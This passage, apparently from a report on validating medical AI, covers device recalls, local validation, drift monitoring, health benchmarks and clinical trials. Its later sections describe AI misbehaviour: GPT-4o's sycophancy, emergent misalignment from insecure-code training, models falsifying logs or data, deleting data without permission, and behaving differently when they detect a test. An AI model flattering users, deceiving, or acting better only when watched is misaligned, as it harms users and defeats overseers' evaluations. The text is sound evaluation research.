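For most devices, the only public information about what happened after authorization is whether they were recalled. In FDA usage, a recall can be a repair or a software fix as well as a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). Those devices had 182 recall events in total, and 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual rate for devices cleared by the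 510(k) route. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a newer analysis, though its data end slightly earlier, in August 2024. Of the 903 devices it covers, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 15 months after authorization.

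Both teams found more recalls among devices without a reported clinical study. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported study and 7.8% of those without one. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Better testing would probably have prevented some of these recalls.

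Hardware could also explain why devices without clinical studies are recalled more often. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12% of products that combine software with hardware, against 2% of standalone software. A CT scanner with an AI feature can overheat or lose power, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study of the feature. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for it, the link became much weaker. For a typical device that combines software with hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Where the public files didn't make clear whether a study existed, the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. They still count this as a risk factor, but by a lenient standard, an 80% probability that the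 risk is raised. Both teams relied on public summaries, which can omit studies that the FDA has seen.

Problems with how people used the device had a stronger, though also uncertain, association with recalls. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when a device is used in a setting unlike the one where its maker tested it, much as happened in Thailand. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* also identifies software changes as a notable contributor to recalls.

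A low recall rate is weak evidence that a device is accurate, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to the device and report it. If pneumonia software starts missing more patients after a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, no error message appears, and each missed patient looks like an ordinary hard case.

### Replacing external validation with local validation

An unchanged model can perform worse over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury built from the records of US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before (AUC around 0.75) but increasingly overestimated risk, while the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. External validation in 2003 could not have measured this change, regardless of how many hospitals it included.

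Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers choose external datasets mostly because they are available, and that a good result on a few of them doesn't make a model safe elsewhere. They also think it is a mistake to expect one model to work everywhere. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital runs, such as when doctors order tests. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also note that Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital.

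In their scheme, a hospital first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, like the shadow deployment in the FDA's proposal, and compares the hidden predictions with what happened. The hospital uses the data to tune the model, puts it into use, and repeats the test at intervals. Repeating the test also lets the hospital check whether its doctors act on the output, which varies between teams and can't be measured with an outside dataset. FDA officials Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf endorsed part of this scheme in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), writing that recurrent local monitoring after sale should be central to health AI.

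The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. When a hospital first tests a frozen model on its own patients, the test is an external validation because the model was built without their data. Youssef and colleagues want many more of these tests, closer to the point of use, and oppose general claims based on a handful of them. They are right that a hospital learns more from 500 of its own patients than from 5,000 at a university hospital on another continent.

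But outside tests are still worth keeping, because a rural hospital may be unable to run its own and would then have no other evidence about the model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition, and as many without it. A hospital that sees 30 cases of a disease a year would need between three and seven years to collect them, by which time the model and the patients will have changed. Somebody also has to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient, and small hospitals rarely have a radiologist free to do it.

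Local testing also comes late, because a hospital has to choose a product before it can test it in silent mode. Without results from other places, it has little more than the vendor's marketing to base that choice on. If it skips silent mode and relies on monitoring, its patients are exposed to any fault until someone detects it. Each tuned version of a model also needs its own test on new patients, so if a thousand hospitals each tune a model, the result is a thousand slightly different models, each tested in one place.

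More recent reviews take a middle position. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the validation to where people will use the model. A tool that a hospital builds for itself may need only local tests, including a silent period, but one meant for use elsewhere also needs tests at other institutions. Britain's breast-screening program followed a similar order in its own study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, with a retrospective test at five screening services before a live feasibility deployment. For commercial software, which is meant for use at more than one institution, it seems right to use outside tests to decide whether a product is worth trying, then a local test to decide whether to switch it on.

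### Detecting drift before the diagnoses arrive

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, or in the data it receives. Comparing predictions with true diagnoses detects it directly, but the diagnoses often arrive late. In PRAIM, the researchers waited at least 200 days after each screening for cancer diagnoses to reach the records, and counting interval cancers takes years. Vara updated its AI models three times during the 20-month study. Clinics will probably have stopped using a version before anyone knows how many interval cancers it missed.

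Until then, a hospital can monitor what it knows immediately, including inputs such as patients' ages, the type of scanner and the share of images the software rejects, and outputs such as the share of examinations tagged as normal. Vara had set its thresholds to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net in 1.5%, and the actual figures were 57% and 1.5%. A sudden drop to 40% in the share tagged as normal would have shown on the first day that something had changed.

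Tracking how many X-rays the software flags can reveal a change but not its cause. Suppose pneumonia software analyzes 1,000 X-rays a week, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags about 180 a week, and if only chance is at work, the number will stay between roughly 144 and 216 in nearly every week. One week it flags 250. A flu outbreak that raised the number of pneumonia patients to 188 could explain the increase, with the software as accurate as before. So could a new X-ray machine that reduced specificity to 82%. Someone has to look at the images to find out which it was.

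The opposite case is worse. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the software misses 20 more patients a week, but weekly flags drop only from 180 to 160, which is well within the normal range. The drop would probably stand out only after about a month of pooled figures, and by then the software would have missed about 80 more patients.

Rereading a random sample of X-rays gives a direct answer sooner, if the sample is large enough and includes images that the software did not flag. Among 100 unflagged X-rays, a radiologist would typically find one pneumonia before the fall in sensitivity and three or four after it, which is too small a difference to rely on. Among 400, the radiologist would typically find about 5 before and 14 after, but reading 400 extra X-rays is a lot of work for a hospital that bought the software to save time. Checking only the flagged images would take less work, but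 it can't reveal patients the software missed.

Even when true diagnoses become available, they can mislead because doctors act on the predictions, a problem Van Calster and colleagues call particularly difficult. Suppose software gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death, their doctors treat them early, and 12 die instead of 20. The software now appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrates it, similar patients will get lower scores, and some may no longer get the early treatment that prevented those deaths. Before adjusting a model, a hospital needs to find out why the predictions and outcomes differ. *From bedside to bench*, a review from June 2026, also warns that validating a tool after deployment has its own difficulties. The silent period is valuable partly because it is the last chance to observe the model before its predictions influence treatment.

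All of this depends on having flags to count and eventual diagnoses to compare them with. A general-purpose chatbot has no single output whose rate a hospital could track, and most of its users' questions never receive a confirmed answer.

### Who should do the monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, without proposing any policy. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that makers evaluate many devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what people measure, which tools and data they use, what should trigger further evaluation, how users' habits affect performance, and what obstacles people face. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already use on a large scale.

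MedTech Dive summarized the more than 100 comments submitted. The industry group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements, arguing that existing quality rules cover surveillance after sale and that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm safety and innovation. It wants the amount of monitoring to depend on a device's risk. That is sensible up to a point, because software that measures bone age needs less scrutiny than software that looks for strokes. But general quality rules let each company decide what to measure, and companies will seldom find missed diagnoses if they don't check for them.

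The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. The kidney models and EuroSCORE are strong evidence against this. They were locked but still became badly calibrated because the patients changed.

Hospitals want monitoring but think manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association asked for requirements ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk, and noted that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to do the monitoring themselves. The American College of Surgeons also said vendors should do the monitoring. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed harms that accuracy figures leave out, including extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan changed.

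Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can monitor diagnostic software alone. A manufacturer can see that flags have jumped at one hospital out of 300, which that hospital might dismiss as a busy week, but it usually can't see the diagnoses. The hospital has the diagnoses but too few patients. A workable rule would probably have hospitals supply the confirmed diagnoses, and manufacturers pool the results and pay for rereading samples. The FDA had asked about this kind of infrastructure, which matters more now that the agency is considering requiring less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring.

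### Loosening review in stages

A pilot in Utah includes monitoring from the start. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a US first. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterward, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

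The first stage resembles silent mode, except that patients get the treatment if the physician agrees. It protects them while the company collects evidence on the people who really use the service, whom no earlier dataset could fully represent. But it includes too few patients to reliably detect rare errors. If one prescription in 500 were seriously wrong, there would be an 82% chance that the first 100 patients included no such case, and a 37% chance that the first 500 included none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 patients without a serious error.

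That review schedule may be acceptable for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from any mistake, and patients will usually notice within weeks if their skin gets worse. The restricted list probably does more for safety than the physicians' reviews. The same schedule would be reckless for the chest-pain app, because a patient might die before a physician reviewed the decision.

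## Tests of general-purpose models on medical tasks

The pneumonia company can find an independent cohort at new hospitals, but this is harder for a laboratory that trained a language model on much of the public internet. The training text probably includes textbooks, exam questions, case reports and patients' accounts of their illnesses, few of which name a hospital that testers could avoid. Testers therefore have to make sure that each test case wasn't in the training data.

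### Keeping test cases out of the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a form of data leakage that splitting the data by patient doesn't prevent. A question can reappear online in a study guide, a translation or a forum thread, where a search for its exact words would miss it. A model trained on those pages may answer that question correctly but fail a similar one.

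Testers can keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and running the test may still send them to the laboratory's servers. They can write new questions, which stay new only until someone publishes them. Or they can use cases that arose after the laboratory collected its training data. This is close to temporal validation, and testers can keep doing it because new cases keep arising.

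A recent example from computer security suggests how much contamination can inflate test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because training on older flaws might have inflated that score, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old version and 5.5% on the new one. The recent flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Both versions ranked the two models in the same order, but scores on the old version were a poor guide to how either model would do on new flaws.

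A newly written medical case can be free of contamination and still be too easy. A doctor who invents a heart attack patient will probably draw on the same textbook description the model learned from, with crushing pain that spreads to the left arm, whereas a real patient may mention indigestion first.

### Conversations graded against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests how models respond in 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that language models wrote most of the conversations under physicians' guidance. Physicians then wrote a total of 48,562 criteria describing a good response to each conversation, and a language model checks responses against them.

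*ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative to HealthBench, points out that strengths can make up for failures in a HealthBench score. The median conversation has 11 criteria. If all counted equally, an answer that met ten of them but never told a user with chest pain to call an ambulance would score 91%. HealthBench partly addresses this with a separate score for critical behaviors such as emergency referrals. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 67.2% overall and 95.7% on the critical behaviors, compared with 32.0% and 88.7% for the older GPT-4o.

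HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, uses questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 50 countries. The selection is deliberately unrepresentative. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, physicians were trying to find the models' weaknesses in about a third of the cases, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

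Physicians also wrote their own answers to these cases, with unlimited time and internet access, and scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 63.4.

On difficult written questions, current models' answers meet more of the criteria that physicians set than physicians' own answers do. Some of this margin may come from the test's design. A doctor answering a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows and lose points for it. *InclusionMed* (2026) warns that the length of an answer can affect automated grades, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. OpenAI also built the test, ran it on its own models, and used GPT-5.4 to grade competitors' answers, whereas the FDA's discussion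 paper asks for graders independent of the model's developer.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did. This is good evidence about written advice, but in a clinic the physicians could also have examined the patient.

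OpenAI also runs automated checks on ChatGPT's health traffic, which it puts at billions of messages a week. It reported that the share of responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Unlike a prepared set of questions, these checks cover health conversations as they occur in actual use. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself, and a check for factual errors doesn't show whether a user with chest pain went to the hospital.

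Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks the models differently from OpenAI. Its *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines tests of medical knowledge, reasoning over long patient records, office work and other abilities, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 61, Claude Fable 5.1 58 and GPT-6 Astra 52. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI measured Astra five points ahead of Fable 5.1. A hospital choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 by overall score could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used.

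In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, the part of the index that covers the long patient records, the best accuracy is 98.9% and the best completeness is 64.8%, achieved by different models. An answer passes the full test only if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. High accuracy alone does not make a summary safe, because one that leaves out a penicillin allergy could be dangerous without contradicting the record.

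Graded conversations test models on new cases, but the cases are no longer new once later models train on them. This is a risk for HealthBench because its cases are public. HealthBench Professional adds clinicians from many countries. Neither test includes a user's reaction to the answer, because grading stops at the model's next reply.

### Repeating and altering the questions

Testers can check whether a correct answer depends on familiar wording by changing details that shouldn't matter and asking again. They might reorder the options in an exam question, rename the patient or describe the same symptoms in everyday language. They can also repeat the original question word for word, since a language model may give a different answer each time. The FDA's proposed robustness tests include both checks.

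*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both checks to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The Google researchers wrote 136 new questions and three variants of each. They have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which limits contamination.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%. Some fall is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are unrelated.

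The five models got at least one correct answer in every family, so they generally had the ability but applied it inconsistently. This matters for medical advice because a user in pain may ask only once. A test that gives a model several attempts and keeps the best answer would hide this inconsistency.

These figures can't be used to estimate error rates in a clinic, because the exam doesn't cover medicine and overrepresents difficult questions. Google kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. This is a reason for a company that wants to use a general-purpose model on X-rays to run each test image several times.

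### Testing ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Altering the questions changed the results in the best-known outside test of a consumer health chatbot. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Health how soon patients in 60 written cases needed care. They gave it 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, and compared the 960 answers with the judgment of three physicians. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency but overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases and understated that of 52% of emergencies.

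In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the released data and found that the second figure, 52%, rests on only four of the 60 cases. Two describe a severe asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each case, and 33 of the 64 answers recommended care too late. The 52% is weak evidence about emergencies in general because it covers only two illnesses and the versions of each case are far from independent trials.

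The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma emergency of their own to five other models, 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free answer:

| Model | Emergency care advised, forced letter | Emergency care advised, free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
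| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The multiple-choice format does not appear to have caused the failures in this table. When the researchers gave six models the four emergency cases from the original study, the models recommended care too late in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free-text answers to the same cases rewritten in a patient's words. When the researchers asked for a single-letter answer to the rewritten cases, the figure was 21%.

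Every free-form answer counted as too late had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the graders grouped this advice with care in 24 to 48 hours. Many of the free-form answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check first, such as a reading or another symptom. In a real conversation the patient would reply, and the model could then send them to the emergency department. A single-message test can't measure whether that happens.

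Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health in their region, so they haven't shown that its advice is safe. They found that a failure rate measured with one answer format shouldn't be taken as a model's failure rate in use. X-ray software doesn't have this problem because it receives an image and returns a score in both the test and the clinic.

The answers treated as correct were also uncertain. A physician who checked a small set of difficult ones often disagreed with the original study about how urgent the case was. As with pneumonia on X-rays, some of the measured error reflects disagreement among doctors.

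Both studies use new cases and were done by researchers outside the companies that made the models, an advantage over OpenAI's own tests. But neither study included patients. The researchers wrote every message and gave exact durations and organized histories that few frightened people would provide.

### Members of the public as users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in 2026, tested 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario and had to say what condition the patient might have and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three language models, including GPT-4o, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

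| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 95% | Under 35% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56% | Under 45% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details when describing the scenario, and they didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestion. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. Many developers use this cheap method, but it did not predict the failures seen with people.

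The experiment resembles a reader study, but a radiologist using pneumonia software sees the same X-ray as the software. A chatbot has only what the user types, so it lacks any details the user leaves out. A score for the model alone therefore overstates how well an untrained user will do with it. In this study, the model alone scored about 60 percentage points higher at naming a condition than users did with its help.

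The gap may be smaller now. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing information, according to OpenAI's physician panel. The participants were also healthy people following a script, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that real triage is the proper test of diagnostic tools for patients, and that human clinicians are still better at it.

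A developer could repeat this study for each major release at fairly modest cost, because it needs volunteers and scenarios but no patients. Each repeat would test the model with new users, which a set of questions can't do, though these users still wouldn't be making decisions about their own health.

### Language models in working clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics around Nairobi, has gone furthest in testing a language model during ordinary care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to an OpenAI model during the visit and warns the officer of possible mistakes.

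OpenAI helped Penda study the tool in 2025 over about 40,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinical officers with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. To test whether patients did better, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

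Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because some clinics were almost entirely in one group. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with AI. If clinics like that one treat sicker people, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. The trial makes a large benefit or a large harm from AI Consult unlikely, but a small benefit is still possible.

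The tool clearly improved the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. They reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%. As in the study by Bean and colleagues, much of the model's good advice may have had no effect on patients' care.

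A 14-day result can also miss benefits. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Finding such a defect early could matter a great deal to the child, even if it changed nothing in the first two weeks.

Using real patients also avoids contamination, because people who fell ill in May 2025 could not have been in the data of a model trained before then. The trial therefore combined new cases, trained users and real conditions, which no test set does. It is weaker evidence of how the tool would perform in new places. Penda had developed the tool in its own clinics, and nearly the same version had already been tested there in the 2025 study, so the trial is closer to temporal validation than to a test at an unfamiliar hospital. The effect varied little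 among the 16 clinics, but they share a records system and regular audits of care. Agweyu and colleagues warn that results could differ in rural or public clinics, and suggest that the benefit might be greater where existing care is weaker. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, and it was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial used GPT-4o, and by the time the results appeared in 2026, newer models scored more than twice as high on HealthBench. Better answers might have prevented more treatment failures, or officers might have ignored them just as often. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to reliably detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions. Even if a clinic network could recruit that many, the developer would probably replace the model before the trial ended.

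## Evidence on how general-purpose models behave outside their tests

The trial in Nairobi tested whether a model's advice was right and whether patients did better with it. Developers also make claims about a model's conduct, such as that it will be honest, refuse to help with crimes, or stay within a customer's instructions. If a patient tells a hospital's chatbot that she feels wonderful since she stopped taking her heart medicine, the model can congratulate her even if it has the medical knowledge to answer correctly.

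A general-purpose model's conduct is harder to validate than the accuracy of pneumonia software, and adding more hospitals to the study would not solve the problem. People can write whatever they like to a chatbot, and they also adapt to its replies. Someone who gets sympathy for a grievance may come back with more grievances. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's behavior. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify logs, the model was deceptive in 3.4% of runs when the instructions stated a goal mildly and in 21% when they stated it strongly.

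Rare failures also matter more for a general-purpose model because so many people use it. If a billion people each sent a chatbot ten messages a week, a failure that occurred once in ten million messages would happen 1,000 times a week. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million independent trials without a failure to rule out that rate.

A language model may also recognize that it is being tested, since it can reason about who wrote a request and why, and it can answer differently if the request looks like a test. X-ray software can often identify the hospital an image came from, but nothing in its training rewards it for reading images better in a study than in a clinic.

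### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a model that passed its checks and then behaved badly in use. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

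Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

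The trial with real users had much of what an external validation needs, including new people, new messages and ordinary use, but the outcome it measured was a weakness. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to the signals it trained the model on. It was therefore judging the model partly by the approval it had partly trained it to win. The pneumonia company would make the same mistake if it trained its software on one radiologist's opinions and then asked that radiologist to grade it at every new hospital.

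A larger trial would probably not have helped, since the sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days of the full release. Testing the changes separately didn't help either, because each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes caused the sycophancy in combination.

OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a release over such problems even when user ratings are good. These measures should catch the same fault if it returns, but they are less likely to catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. The ways people use the model also keep changing. OpenAI observed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so a sample of messages from 2024 would have underrepresented the users whom a flattering model could hurt most.

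### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. This suggests that the models had learned something about the kind of assistant that writes such code, and not only a bad coding habit.

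Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is uneven, so a model may answer one unrelated question badly and the next one normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes of this variation. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task but found no strong example of a schedule that taught the task equally well with less broad damage. They had more success predicting how well aligned the model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training, using the activity that the question produced inside the model beforehand. The training shifted this internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions, which helps explain how the damage spreads.

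A developer might use such predictions to decide which questions to retest after further training, though someone would still have to write the questions. The finding matters to any company that adapts a general-purpose model. If the pneumonia company trains a licensed model further on X-ray reports, the laboratory will have tested the honesty and harmlessness of a different model from the one hospitals will use. Betley and colleagues trained on bad conduct, so their results don't show that accurate X-ray reports would do damage. But given those results, the company can't assume that its training affects only how the model reads X-rays, and it should repeat the conduct tests on the finished product.

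### Models that recognize a test

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when researchers were testing its safety, and sometimes included this in its replies to them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has since become common in the strongest models. Citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

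How common the ability appears depends on how researchers measure it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared standard tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with replayed ones, in which the model writes a new reply to a message from a real user's earlier conversation.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard tests |
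|---|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the exchange as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Its reasoning mentions how people will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Its reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27%, in tests of conduct |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every standard test when asked, usually from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It thought about being tested much less often when nobody asked. Some of its apparent mistakes on real conversations were understandable because the users were informally testing it or asking for help with schoolwork.

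#### When awareness biases a result

A model's awareness of being tested biases the result only if the model acts differently when it suspects a test, and if it recognizes tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test. Suppose a model helps with 10% of harmful requests it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 90% of test requests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, the measured rate of harmful help will be 1.9%, while the rate in use will be 9.6%. The two rates would match if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, which is why replayed conversations are useful.

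A model that recognizes a mathematics exam may still get a fair score, since it would normally try to solve the problems whether or not it was being tested. Recognizing the test is more likely to distort results when the test measures conduct. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

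The simplest check is to exclude cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 53% fewer, although with so few cases the plausible range is roughly 30% to 70%. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of attempts and Sol in 2.8%, so Astra might have looked better only because it was more careful when it suspected a test. But Astra still had about 57% fewer flags after OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown awareness, so the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

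A model might behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that the signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavior tests, including some in which the model wrote nothing about being tested. Anthropic then weakened the patterns of activity associated with awareness and ran tests again. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, the altered model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Ordinary tests may therefore have overstated how well this model would refuse misuse in actual use, with less effect on its deception scores. The evidence isn't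 conclusive, because weakening one pattern can disturb other things in the network.

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

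### Replaying real conversations

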